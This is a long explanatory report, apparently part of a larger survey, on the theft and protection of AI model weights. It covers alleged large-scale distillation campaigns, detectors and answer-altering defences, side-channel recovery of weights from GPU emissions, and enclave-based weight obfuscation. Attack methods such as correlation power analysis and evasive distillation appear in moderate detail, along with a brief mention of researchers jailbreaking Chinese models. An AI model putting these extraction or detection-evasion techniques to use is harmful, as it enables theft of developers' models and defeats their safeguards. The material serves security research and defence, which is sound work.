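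The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published advisory AA26-251A. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (WaterISAC, *Joint Advisory*, 2026). According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, they said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 from versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly spread their queries over the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, and aggregators that resell many models through one account and strip out details about the user. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, adds that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, which saved money.

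The Chinese government replied the next day. Chan reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including US companies. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

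### Ordinary practice or theft

The two governments agree about the technique itself. The advisory describes distillation as legitimate and useful in AI research, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The US agencies object to distilling someone else's model against its terms of use.

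Breaking terms of use is a weaker charge than stealing a file, and the commerce ministry is right that the word "attack" makes a common method sound sinister. The 24,000 fake accounts are harder to excuse, because a company that believes it is entitled to a rival's answers has no need to hide its identity. If the figures are right, this is the strongest part of the US case. But outsiders can't check the figures, because only the developers hold the logs, and the developers have a commercial interest in the outcome.

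Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes tests in which a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences jailbroke several Chinese models and asked about their origins. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These answers suggest distillation, but the web is full of text that other people have generated with ChatGPT and Claude, and a model trained on scraped pages could pick up the same answers even if its developer never queried either one.

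The agencies also claimed, as quoted by CyberScoop, that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. This seems unlikely in terms of volume. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges come to 16 billion tokens, whereas developers train large models on trillions. A distiller still has to build a capable model by other means before the answers are much use. The claim is more plausible if it refers to value. The Jamestown Foundation points out that reasoning is among the most expensive abilities to develop. A few billion well-chosen tokens of worked solutions may save a company much of that expense.

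### How much carries over

How much a student improves depends a lot on its starting point. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, fine-tuned students with 7 or 8 billion parameters on answers from Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion. They measured the share of test problems each student solved before and after fine-tuning.

| Test | Student | Before | After |
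|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% |

These are large gains, but the two student models for mathematics were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, and they were tested without any examples in the prompt. Part of the improvement probably came from learning how to set out an answer, which they could have learned from any competent source of answers.

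The results in the October benchmark are much less impressive. To compare attacks, Liu and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama as the victim and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, already trained to follow instructions, as the student. With the simplest attack, the student averaged 60.7% over six tests after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. Since a hundred times as many queries did not raise the score, the student could probably have achieved most of it before the attack. After 10,000 queries, the student's wording had also become less like the victim's, and its output was badly repetitive. The training procedure may have been at fault, so the result is weak evidence of a limit on distillation in general.

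A student's test scores were also a poor guide to how closely it resembled the victim. The Model Leeching attack keeps only the final answer from each reply. Its student scored about as well on average as the plain student, which had seen full replies, but its writing was nothing like the victim's. It also solved only 77% of the school mathematics problems, against 85% for the plain student. The two attacks used different prompts and training settings, so this gap is only weak evidence that the worked steps matter for mathematics.

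Neither experiment closely resembles the alleged campaigns, which involved stronger victim models, far more capable student models and over a thousand times as many exchanges as the benchmark's largest test. It therefore remains unclear how much training on answers from Claude or ChatGPT contributed to any Chinese frontier model.

A student model keeps what it has learned after the original model's developer closes the distiller's accounts. Losing access would hurt the distiller at the next generation, when there are new abilities to copy. CNAS argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of US models they distil. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes Kratsios's opposing argument that companies which build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models, because developers are getting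 better at blocking distillation.

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. This is plausible because the distiller chooses the prompts and has little reason to collect refusals. Someone who copies the weight files instead gets a model that refuses dangerous requests, although fine-tuning can soon remove those refusals.

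### Spotting a distiller in the traffic

The US agencies advised developers to look harder for unusual prompts, accounts, networks and patterns of use, according to MeriTalk. Detection is difficult because a distiller's question about medicine or algebra looks like an ordinary user's.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore judge queries in batches of 1,500. Their software converts every query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that it can measure how similar any two queries are. It then compares the new batch with a batch of past traffic known to be innocent:

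$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{(average similarity within the old batch)} + \text{(average within the new batch)} - 2 \times \text{(average between the two)}$$

If both batches contain the same mix of questions, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. A batch with an unusual concentration of questions gives a higher value. The detector learns its threshold by comparing innocent batches with each other, so the provider needs no examples of attacks.

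Across fourteen combinations of attack and normal traffic, the detector raised a false alarm on 0.3% of innocent batches. It caught every batch that consisted entirely of attack queries, 94% of those with one attack query in ten, and 59% of those with one in twenty. In one test, an attacker who chose more ordinary queries reduced detection of the one-in-twenty batches from 84% to 70%, but the resulting student model's accuracy also fell from 76% to 67%.

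A service that handles 100 million queries a day would have about 67,000 batches to check, and a 0.3% false alarm rate would produce 200 false alarms a day. Each alarm covers 1,500 queries, most of which may come from innocent customers, so someone would still have to identify the distiller. Checking accounts one at a time would not help much against the campaign that Anthropic described, because an account with 670 exchanges never fills a batch. If a popular service checked all its traffic together, the distiller's queries would make up well under one in twenty.

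The provider also needs clean records to compare against. Mixing 1% attack queries into the supposedly innocent traffic cut detection of the one-in-twenty batches from 60% to 31%. At 5%, the detector flagged 63% of innocent batches. Distillers have allegedly been at work since 2024, so a provider can't assume that last year's traffic is clean.

In the October benchmark, which shares two researchers with the detector paper, the same detector caught every batch from an attack called QEDKS. This attack starts from three questions and keeps generating follow-ups, which makes its traffic unusually narrow. The detector caught none of the batches from another attack, which uses a fixed list of questions, 80% of which real people had typed into chatbots. The test was small, with 20 attack batches for each method and four innocent ones, and each batch held only 50 queries instead of 1,500. The failure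 still matters because a distiller can get real people's questions for free.

### Changing the answers

If a provider cannot identify which customers are distilling its model, it can try to give everyone answers that are useful to read but make poor training data. In antidistillation sampling, the provider uses a proxy student model to estimate which tokens would most harm a model trained on them, then makes those tokens more likely to be sampled. DOGe retrains the last layer of the provider's model for a similar purpose. Trace rewriting uses a language model to reword each complete answer before the customer receives it.

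The benchmark by Liu and colleagues tested all three defences against three kinds of student model. The figures are the students' average accuracy in per cent after 1,000 queries, so a good defence lowers them.

| How the student learns | Unaltered answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates answers to a fixed list of questions (SeqKD) | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
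| Imitates answers to questions it generates (QEDKS) | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| Learns to prefer the victim's answers to its own (SODA) | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |

Only one of the nine combinations lowered accuracy by more than about a point, and two raised it. Differences this small could be due to chance. A provider could alter its answers more heavily, but customers would notice.

The agencies advised providers to alter answers subtly, and only when they suspect malicious distillation. This spares most customers, but it makes the defence depend on detection, which is sometimes wrong. A student whose homework sessions resemble a distillation run would get worse answers and have no way of finding out.

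Diao and colleagues try to avoid this by changing only the random numbers used to generate each answer, which leaves its quality unchanged. Their system groups questions by meaning and counts how often each account has asked something from each group. The group and the count determine the seed for the random choice of tokens. A customer with one account gets a new seed every time and notices no difference. A distiller who asks similar questions from 50 accounts gets the same seed 50 times, and so gets many near-identical answers instead of 50 varied ones.

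In the simplest case, all the accounts request the same thing and the extra accounts add nothing. With $K$ accounts making $T$ queries each, the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data normally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. With shared seeds it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$, which makes the gap about seven times as wide for 50 accounts.

The measured effect on language models was smaller. Llama-3.1-8B gained 19 points on school mathematics instead of 30, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 8.5 points on programming instead of 15. Across the five tests in the table above, students kept between 56% and 81% of their usual improvement. The paper's text gives larger reductions for school mathematics than its table does, but the table's arithmetic is consistent. The set-up also favoured the defence, because the simulated distiller asked every question in ten different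 wordings. A distiller who asked each question once, or sent all similar questions through the same account, would lose very little. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the method weakens as a distiller's questions become more varied, and that researchers who legitimately use many accounts would also get less varied answers.

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) proposes wasting the distiller's queries on obscure topics. When a session looks suspicious, the system adds a sentence to its answer that mentions an obscure but genuine topic, such as the medieval theory of bodily humours in a medical service. An automated distiller that picks its next question from the previous answer then asks about that topic, and each further answer mentions more topics of the same kind. In tests on GPT-4.1, student models agreed with the victim model 6.2% less often on average. The defence does not work against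 a distiller that uses a fixed list of questions, and its signs of suspicion include words such as "define", "explain" and "which", which many ordinary users also type.

Other methods allow distillation but try to mark the answers so that the owner can later recognise a student model trained on them.

The distillers in all these experiments used only the victim model's answers, so hiding its weights would not have stopped them. A developer that wants to keep an ability from being copied has to restrict who can use it, which for a product with millions of customers means giving up much of the model's expected revenue.

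## Reading weights from a chip's power use and radio emissions

An attacker who can put a sensor near a chip can learn about the weights of a model running on it without breaking into any software. A chip draws slightly more power when more of its bits switch between 0 and 1, and the changing current gives off faint radio waves. Researchers have used both signals to recover weights, but so far only some of those in the first layer or two of a network, mostly on small devices that an attacker could take apart.

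### Testing guesses against a recording

A processor usually computes a weighted sum step by step. It multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running sum, which it keeps in a small store called a register:

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + x_j w_j$$

The attacker knows the inputs $x_j$, from supplying or observing them, and works out one weight at a time. For each possible value of $w_j$, they calculate what the running sum would become and how many bits of the register would flip. They also run the network on many inputs and record the power use or radio signal each time as a trace. The right guess should give the predictions that correlate best with the traces. This method, called correlation analysis, comes from attacks on the secret keys of ciphers.

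Suppose the register starts at zero and the attacker is trying to tell whether the weight is 3 or 5. With an input of 5, a weight of 3 gives 15, or 1111 in binary, so four bits flip. The readings below are invented.

| Input | Reading | Bits that flip if the weight is 3 | Bits that flip if the weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 19.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 24.2 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 22.1 | 3 | 3 |

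The readings have a correlation of 0.998 with the predictions for 3 and −0.06 with those for 5, so the weight is probably 3. It could also be 6, which gives the same predictions because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. Testing the next weight usually shows which guess is right, because the running sum then starts from a different value for each.

On a real chip, noise from thousands of other operations obscures the signal. With $N$ traces, a wrong guess typically reaches a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ by chance. If the right guess has a correlation of only 0.001, the attacker needs well over a million traces to distinguish it from the wrong ones.

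The running sum lets the attacker guess weights separately. A computer can easily try all 65,536 possible values of a 16-bit weight, while guessing two weights together involves 4.3 billion combinations.

### What researchers have recovered from real chips

Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to recover weights from a GPU by this method, in *BarraCUDA*. They recorded radio emissions at very close range from NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and smart cameras. They attacked convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition. These layers slide a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. The first network they tried had two such layers with only five weights each, and the attack took 15 million traces, collected over ten days.

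By 2025 they had moved on to EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image classifier with millions of weights. On the Jetson Nano, they reported recovering 9,564 weights and biases (constants added to the sums) from the model's first two layers, using up to 20 million traces. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered 316 weights from the first layer using at most 3 million traces. They could not recover the second layer there because the chip combines four 8-bit weights before it stores a result, so an attacker would have to guess all four together, from 4.3 billion possible combinations.

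The attack assumes that the thief has the device in hand, knows the network's architecture and can see its inputs. The thief also needs a second device of the same kind to find out when the weights leak. Knowing the architecture is a fairly mild assumption, since many companies use published designs and other side channels can reveal unpublished ones. The tests were less realistic in using random weights instead of trained ones.

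The researchers informed NVIDIA of the problem in September 2023. NVIDIA rated it as low severity and advised users to prevent physical access, which a data centre can do but a company that sells cameras with a model inside cannot.

Much the same team improved the method in *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2026), which attacks tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that do most of the matrix multiplication in language models. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and many threads in a group multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same moment. BarraCUDA predicts the bit flips for one thread and treats the rest as noise. Kraken adds up the predictions for every result in the group that depends on the same weight, so more of the emissions count as signal. It can also combine several moments at which the chip uses that weight.

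On a Jetson Orin Nano, Kraken recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. It needed about 100,000 traces on average, compared with about 300,000 for BarraCUDA on the same type of board. The attackers had to choose the inputs, setting three of every four to zero so that only one weight affected each result.

Horvath and colleagues also tested a much larger chip, the RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU. They placed an antenna one metre away, behind a sheet of glass, while the GPU ran the language model Llama 3.2 1B. They tried to recover one weight from each of three attention matrices in the first layer, assuming they already knew the seven weights before each one. After 2 million traces, the true value ranked first out of 5,106 candidates in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. This is good evidence that weights affect the signal at that distance,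 but they identified only one of the model's more than one billion weights. The researchers say that exploiting the leak is not yet practical.

They suggest that a thief might not need to steal the whole model. Many companies adapt an open model with a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A thief can download the original model and would have to steal only the additional weights. But a typical set has hundreds of thousands of weights or more, and the experiment did not recover any LoRA weights.

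Much simpler chips leak far more clearly. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) measured the power use of an Arm Cortex-M4, a microcontroller of the kind found in household devices, as it ran a network with 67 weights. They recovered one weight exactly, a 32-bit number with over four billion possible values. They first recorded 50,000 runs with weights they had chosen themselves, to learn how the signal varies with the number of bits set to 1. The attack then had a 99% success rate with 171 power traces of the target network, and succeeded in every trial with 263.

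The strongest wrong candidates were the true weight divided by powers of two, the same ambiguity as between 3 and 6 in the example above. The success rates come from repeated trials on a single weight, the first in the first layer, whose input the researchers chose. They learned the signal on the same board they later attacked, whereas a thief would normally have to learn it on a different one. The chip was set up to multiply in software, in many small steps, which probably gave the researchers more to measure than a hardware multiplier would have.

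### Why a whole network is much harder

All these attacks stopped within the first two layers. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an ideal attacker with a noise-free count of the bits that flip, to find out what a complete theft would take. Three of the researchers had also worked on BarraCUDA, so they were partly testing their own earlier assumptions. The simulated attacker guessed the weights of trained image classifiers one by one, so early mistakes could spoil later guesses, as they would in a real attack.

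| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher | Not applicable | 16 bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

The trace count for AES is for recovering the exact key, while the counts for the networks are for making a copy about as accurate as the original. Qaiss and colleagues used 150,000 traces on the smallest network and still could not recover all its exact weights. On ResNet-18 they stopped at 200,000 traces, by which point the computing for the analysis had cost more than $5,000.

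Depth seems to matter much more than size, since VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights. The researchers conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. Three networks are weak evidence for this, but the layers within VGG-11 fit the same pattern. The second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000.

One cause is that the data become less varied as they pass through the network. Correlation analysis tests guesses at a weight by comparing how their predictions change with the input, so it fails if the inputs hardly change. A cipher keeps its data varied by scrambling them at each step, but an image classifier starts with thousands of numbers and discards detail until only a few scores remain (ten in these tests). In the deeper layers, many inputs are zero for almost every image because ReLU replaces negative numbers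 with zero. A weight whose input is always zero never changes the running sum, so the measurements don't reveal it.

Earlier experiments with random weights gave a misleading picture of how far into a network the attack can reach. When Qaiss and colleagues filled the eight-layer network with random weights, its intermediate values either grew too large for the number format or shrank towards zero. From the fourth or fifth layer onwards, every weight they recovered was wrong. The attack got much further with trained weights, and further still with realistic images instead of random pixels. Choosing the position in the image where each weight's input varied most also helped. Without this step, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces.

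The other cause is rounding. Most networks compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between neighbouring values widen as the values grow. In the 16-bit format, numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.0005 apart, while numbers just above 8 are about 0.008 apart. If the running sum is 8 and the input is 1, a weight of 0.5 gives 8.5. The next possible weight, 0.50049, gives 8.50049, which the chip rounds to 8.5. Both guesses produce the same result, so even a perfect sensor could not tell them apart from that input.

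Collisions between neighbouring weights are very common. They occurred with about half of all inputs for the second weight in a sum, and with close to 100% for weights late in long sums, where the running total had grown large. The attacker has to keep collecting traces until an input separates the candidates, and may never find one.

This is also why an approximate copy takes so much less work. If the chip computes the same sum with either weight, a thief can use either one. Qaiss and colleagues changed a single weight by the smallest possible amount and found that, within a few additions, over 80% of the running sums matched the originals. ReLU removes more errors because it turns all negative numbers into zero, so an error disappears when the right and wrong sums are both negative. A cipher key with one wrong bit is useless, but the copy of the eight-layer network matched the original's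 accuracy of about 84% after 5,000 traces, even though some of its weights were still wrong. Occasionally the attack reversed the sign of every weight behind one of the ten scores, which ruined the copy's accuracy for that class. A few labelled images were enough to find and fix the mistake.

If an attack fails after recovering only a model's early layers, the thief can keep those layers and train the rest, matching the original with less training data than starting from scratch would need.

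All these trace counts are for an attacker with a perfect sensor. Adding even a little simulated noise raised the number of traces needed about a hundredfold. To estimate a realistic noise level, the researchers adjusted the noise in their simulation until the results matched BarraCUDA's. As in BarraCUDA, they filled in the true values of all earlier weights before testing each new one, which prevents mistakes from spreading. The matching noise level was about fifty times the largest signal a 16-bit register could produce.

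At that noise level, an attack on a trained EfficientNet-B0 that got no help with earlier weights used 12.24 million traces and recovered only 34% of the first layer's weights exactly and less than 2% of the second layer's. The noise estimate is indirect and reflects BarraCUDA's method. Kraken's better predictions would reduce the number of traces needed, but that number roughly doubles with each layer, so a threefold improvement is small in comparison.

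### Which devices are at risk

The most exposed models run on devices that an attacker can buy, open and operate for days, such as smart cameras, drones, robots and simple electronics. These models tend to be small, and many use 8-bit integers, which avoid the rounding problem. That might make them easier to attack, though Qaiss and colleagues did not test this. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack, even on these devices, that has recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth. A company that ships a valuable model on hardware it does not control should still expect these attacks to improve, as they did between BarraCUDA and Kraken.

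A language model in a data centre is much harder to steal this way. The ideal attacker in the simulation failed on a model with 21 layers and 11 million weights, while GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion weights. Large models also run on many GPUs, each with far more processing units than a Jetson. Horváth and colleagues expect that an attacker might need several sensors for a single large GPU.

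Attackers also have less control over the inputs in a language model. They can choose which words to send, but the model turns each token into a fixed row of numbers, so they cannot set most of the inputs to zero as they did on the Jetson. On the RTX 4090, each stored result depends on eight 16-bit weights, or $2^{128}$ combinations. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues reduce this to at most $2^{44}$, about 18 trillion, for each weight, but only if the attacker can hold the contribution of the other seven constant. They think this might require something as elaborate as disturbing the chip with a laser.

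Someone with that much time beside an open server would probably do better to record the data crossing its memory bus. RAND's estimates for state attackers cover all side channels, not just emissions. No published work suggests that anyone could read a whole frontier model from its emissions, although intelligence agencies would be unlikely to publish such a result.

### Countermeasures and their costs

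The standard defences also come from cryptography. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys them for neural networks but describes their overhead only in words, so it is hard to say how much slower a protected model would be.

Masking splits each secret into random parts. For every run the chip picks a new random number $r$ and computes

$$xw = x(w - r) + xr$$

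as two separate products. Each part looks random on its own, so predictions based on $w$ no longer correlate with either. The price is at least twice as many multiplications. ReLU needs extra work as well, because neither part shows whether their total is positive. Mohammadi and colleagues list higher latency and a moderate increase in power use. Attackers can still defeat masking by combining readings from both parts, though they need more traces to do it.

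Shuffling runs the multiplications in a random order. If a kernel has nine weights, a given moment in the trace involves the weight the attacker is targeting only one time in nine. The correlation falls to about a ninth, so the attacker needs about 81 times as many traces. Adding together the readings from all nine moments can reduce this to about nine times. Much of a GPU's speed comes from doing the same operations in a fixed order, so shuffling slows it down. Shuffling also uses more power.

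*BarraCUDA* also proposes a measure with less overhead, which is to start the running sum from the layer's bias instead of zero. The chip has to add the bias anyway, and the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together, a choice among 4.3 billion combinations for 16-bit values. This measure does not work in the 8-bit software that Horváth and colleagues studied, where the bias has a different number format from the running sum.

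Other defences change the hardware:

- Balanced circuits flip the same number of bits whatever the data, but they are larger and slower, and nobody can add them to a chip that is already on sale.
- A noise generator on the chip hides the signal at the cost of extra power. Doubling the noise makes the attacker collect about four times as many traces.
- Metal shielding adds weight and expense but hardly affects speed. Horvath and colleagues expect it to stop attacks from a distance without any masking or shuffling, but the owner of a camera or drone can simply take it off.

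## Obfuscating weights so that an untrusted processor can use them

When a developer puts a model on a customer's phone or server, the customer can steal it by opening the app's files or reading the device's memory while the model runs, which is much easier than measuring radio emissions. Developers accept the risk because some businesses won't send their data to outside servers, and because a car or robot can't wait for a reply over a network, as Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) explain in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. Weight obfuscation is meant to let customers run a model on their own hardware without holding usable weights.

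### What encryption and code obfuscation achieve

Most mobile apps that contain their own models leave them unprotected, according to earlier research that Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) cite in *TZ-LLM*. Anyone can unpack such an app and copy the model. Other apps encrypt the model file, which stops a thief who only unpacks the app, but the decrypted weights are still in the device's memory when the model runs.

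Some developers also obfuscate the app's code by renaming its functions and scrambling its structure, which makes the decryption routine harder to find. But a thief who controls the phone's operating system does not need to find it. They can wait for the app to decrypt the weights and then copy them from memory.

A developer can keep the decrypted weights out of the operating system's reach by sending the key only to an attested enclave, as in *Amulet* (2025). The developer still needs to obfuscate the weights because the enclave cannot run the model at a reasonable speed.

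### Why a small enclave needs help

The enclaves researchers mostly use for this are Intel's SGX, found in some PC and server processors, and Arm's TrustZone, found in phones. Neither normally includes the GPU or the NPU (neural processing unit), the chip that does a phone's AI calculations. Enclaves on customers' devices also have little secure memory, typically 128 megabytes or less according to *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The language model Llama-3-8B needs 8 gigabytes even at one byte per weight.

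Wang, Shi and colleagues ran that model in TrustZone using only the main processor of a small board computer that also had an NPU. The model took 11.6 seconds to start and another 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. The NPU would have processed the prompt 12.5 times as fast, but it was on the unprotected side of the device.

Estimates of the slowdown from running a whole model in an enclave vary widely, because the slowdown depends heavily on the hardware and the baseline. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites a slowdown of about 50 times, and Xiong and colleagues report 112 times. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 running entirely inside SGX, so these enclaves can run a language model, but on a typical customer's device they are too slow or too small to do it well.

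The usual solution is a TEE-shielded partition, which splits each layer's work between the enclave and an untrusted processor. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that multiplying by weights makes up about 66% of a transformer's computation. Multiplication within attention, which involves no weights, makes up another 25%, and everything else, including the non-linear functions, less than 8%. The enclave can therefore do the lighter work and send the heavy multiplications to the GPU.

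Early designs kept a few parts of the model in the enclave and left the rest exposed. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) sorts these designs by which parts they protected, such as the first layers, the last layers, some randomly chosen middle layers, or the largest weights. A thief could still copy most of the model and rebuild the missing part with a little training. Later designs give the GPU nearly all the weights, but obfuscate them first.

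### Obfuscate, compute, recover

Before a weight matrix $W$ reaches the GPU, the enclave or the developer turns it into an obfuscated matrix $\widetilde{W}$. The GPU multiplies the layer's input $X$ by this matrix and returns $X\widetilde{W}$. The enclave uses the transformation's secret key to recover $XW$. It then applies the layer's non-linear function and prepares the input for the next multiplication.

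The recovered $XW$ has to stay in the enclave, because anyone who saw enough inputs with their true outputs could solve for $W$ using the algebra in the first section. Recovering $XW$ also has to take much less computation than the original multiplication, which rules out the most obvious way of hiding $W$.

Suppose the enclave adds a matrix $R$ of random numbers, the same size as $W$. The GPU gets only $W + R$, which hides $W$ well, and it returns

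$$X(W + R) = XW + XR$$

The enclave must subtract $XR$, but computing $XR$ takes as many multiplications as computing $XW$. For one token and a square matrix with 8,192 rows, each takes about 67 million, so using the GPU saves the enclave no multiplications. The enclave can't compute $XR$ in advance, because $X$ depends on what the user types.

Precomputation becomes possible if the enclave masks the input instead of the weights:

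$$(X + M)W = XW + MW$$

Neither $M$ nor $W$ depends on the user, so the enclave can calculate $MW$ beforehand and only has to subtract it when the GPU returns its answer. *From Models to Services* (2026) explains that Slalom, the 2019 system that pioneered splitting the work between an enclave and a GPU, uses this method. Slalom hides the user's data from the GPU, but the GPU still sees $W$.

Li and colleagues' system, TransLinkGuard, uses an input mask to help hide the weights. The developer shuffles the rows of a weight matrix, and the enclave shuffles the entries of the input to match. The GPU has just calculated that input in its original order, so a thief could compare the two versions and work out the secret order. The enclave therefore adds a mask before shuffling. The system converts its numbers to integers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours on a clock wrap around at twelve,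 so that every masked value is equally likely and the mask hides the input completely.

A mask like this is safe only if the enclave uses it once, and each new mask needs a new $MW$. Saini and colleagues point out that computing $MW$ during use would bring back the full multiplication. In practice, designers store a small set of masks with their products, and the enclave combines the masks using fresh random coefficients. The same combination of the stored products gives the amount to subtract. With ten stored pairs and the 8,192-row matrix, this takes about 164,000 multiplications per token instead of 67 million. But the combined masks are less random than they look, and Saini and colleagues used this to recover a model's weights.

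### Four cheap transformations

The other way to save work is to transform $W$ itself, but only in ways that the enclave can undo with little computation. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that the weight transformations in a range of published schemes reduce to four. The last column below gives the number of multiplications or divisions needed to recover the output for 768 tokens and a $W$ with 768 rows and columns. The original product takes 453 million multiplications.

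| Transformation | What the GPU gets | What the enclave does to the result | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask $S$ | $W + S$, with a few entries changed | Subtracts $XS$ | 4.5 million if $S$ changes 1% of entries |
| Low-rank mask $L = AB^\top$ | $W + L$, with all or most entries changed | Subtracts $(XA)B^\top$ | 2.4 million if $A$ has two columns |
| Column scaling $D$ | $WD$, with each column multiplied by a secret number | Divides each column by its number | 0.6 million |
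| Column permutation $\Pi$ | $W\Pi$, with the columns in a secret order | Puts the columns back in order | None, only copying |

A low-rank mask can change every entry of $W$ using only combinations of the few columns of $A$. The enclave multiplies the input by those columns and then combines the results, so it never has to multiply by a full-sized matrix.

A small example shows scaling and permutation together. Let $W$ have the columns (1, 2) and (3, −1), and let the input be (1, 1). The true product is (3, 2). The enclave multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 5, which gives (2, 4) and (15, −5), and then swaps them. The GPU receives

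$$\widetilde{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 15 & 2 \\ -5 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and returns (10, 6). The enclave swaps the numbers back to (6, 10), divides them by 2 and 5, and gets (3, 2).

The enclave could also add a low-rank mask before scaling and swapping the columns. Suppose it uses a single secret column, $v = (2, 1)$, and adds it once to the first column of $W$ and twice to the second. The columns become (3, 3) and (7, 1). After the same scaling and swap, the GPU returns (40, 12). Undoing the swap and the scaling gives (6, 8), which still contains the mask. The enclave multiplies the input by $v$, which gives 3, and subtracts 3 from the first number and 6 from the second to get (3, 2) again. It multiplies the input by $v$ only once, however many columns $W$ has.

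All four transformations combined give the general form

$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

and the enclave recovers the product by undoing the outermost transformations first:

$$XW = (X\widetilde{W})\,\Pi^{-1}D^{-1} - XS - (XA)B^\top$$

Zhou and colleagues proved that any sequence of the four, in any order, can be rewritten in this form if recovery remains cheap. Two permutations in a row amount to one permutation, and two scalings to one scaling. If a designer scales the columns first and adds a low-rank mask $L'$ afterwards, the result is

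$$WD + L' = (W + L'D^{-1})D$$

where $L'D^{-1}$ is simply another low-rank mask. A designer therefore gains nothing fundamentally new by piling on more rounds of the same transformations.

### Where published schemes fit

The table classifies six schemes this way. With a fixed key, the GPU always uses the same version of a matrix, while with a refreshed key, the enclave changes the version from time to time.

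| Scheme | Form | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Soter (2022) | $WD$, with one number for the whole matrix | Refreshed |
| NNSplitter (2023) | $W + S$ | Fixed |
| TransLinkGuard (2024) | $W\Pi$, or the same shuffle applied to rows | Fixed |
| TSQP (2025) | $WD$ | Fixed |
| LoRO (2025) | $W + L$ | Refreshed |
| ArrowCloak (2025) | $(W + L)D\Pi$ | Refreshed |

NNSplitter changes about 0.002% of the weights and stores their correct values in the enclave. In a 768 by 768 matrix, that would be about 12 of 590,000 weights. Soter's scaling hides less because one secret number applies to a whole matrix, but Soter also keeps about 20% of the weights in the enclave.

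TSQP is for models that store their weights as small integers to save space. These models already need a scale factor to convert the integers back to their real values, and TSQP keeps that factor secret. The developer also has to train the model to make its weights less like those of the public model it came from. According to Wang, Shi and colleagues, other obfuscation schemes do not work with these models. That incompatibility is a serious drawback on phones, where memory is scarce.

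Xiong and colleagues designed LoRO to get the effect of a dense mask while using less secure memory. Storing full-sized masks for a 7-billion-parameter model could take several gigabytes. LoRO needs only megabytes because it generates its masks from a few small factors that it reuses across layers.

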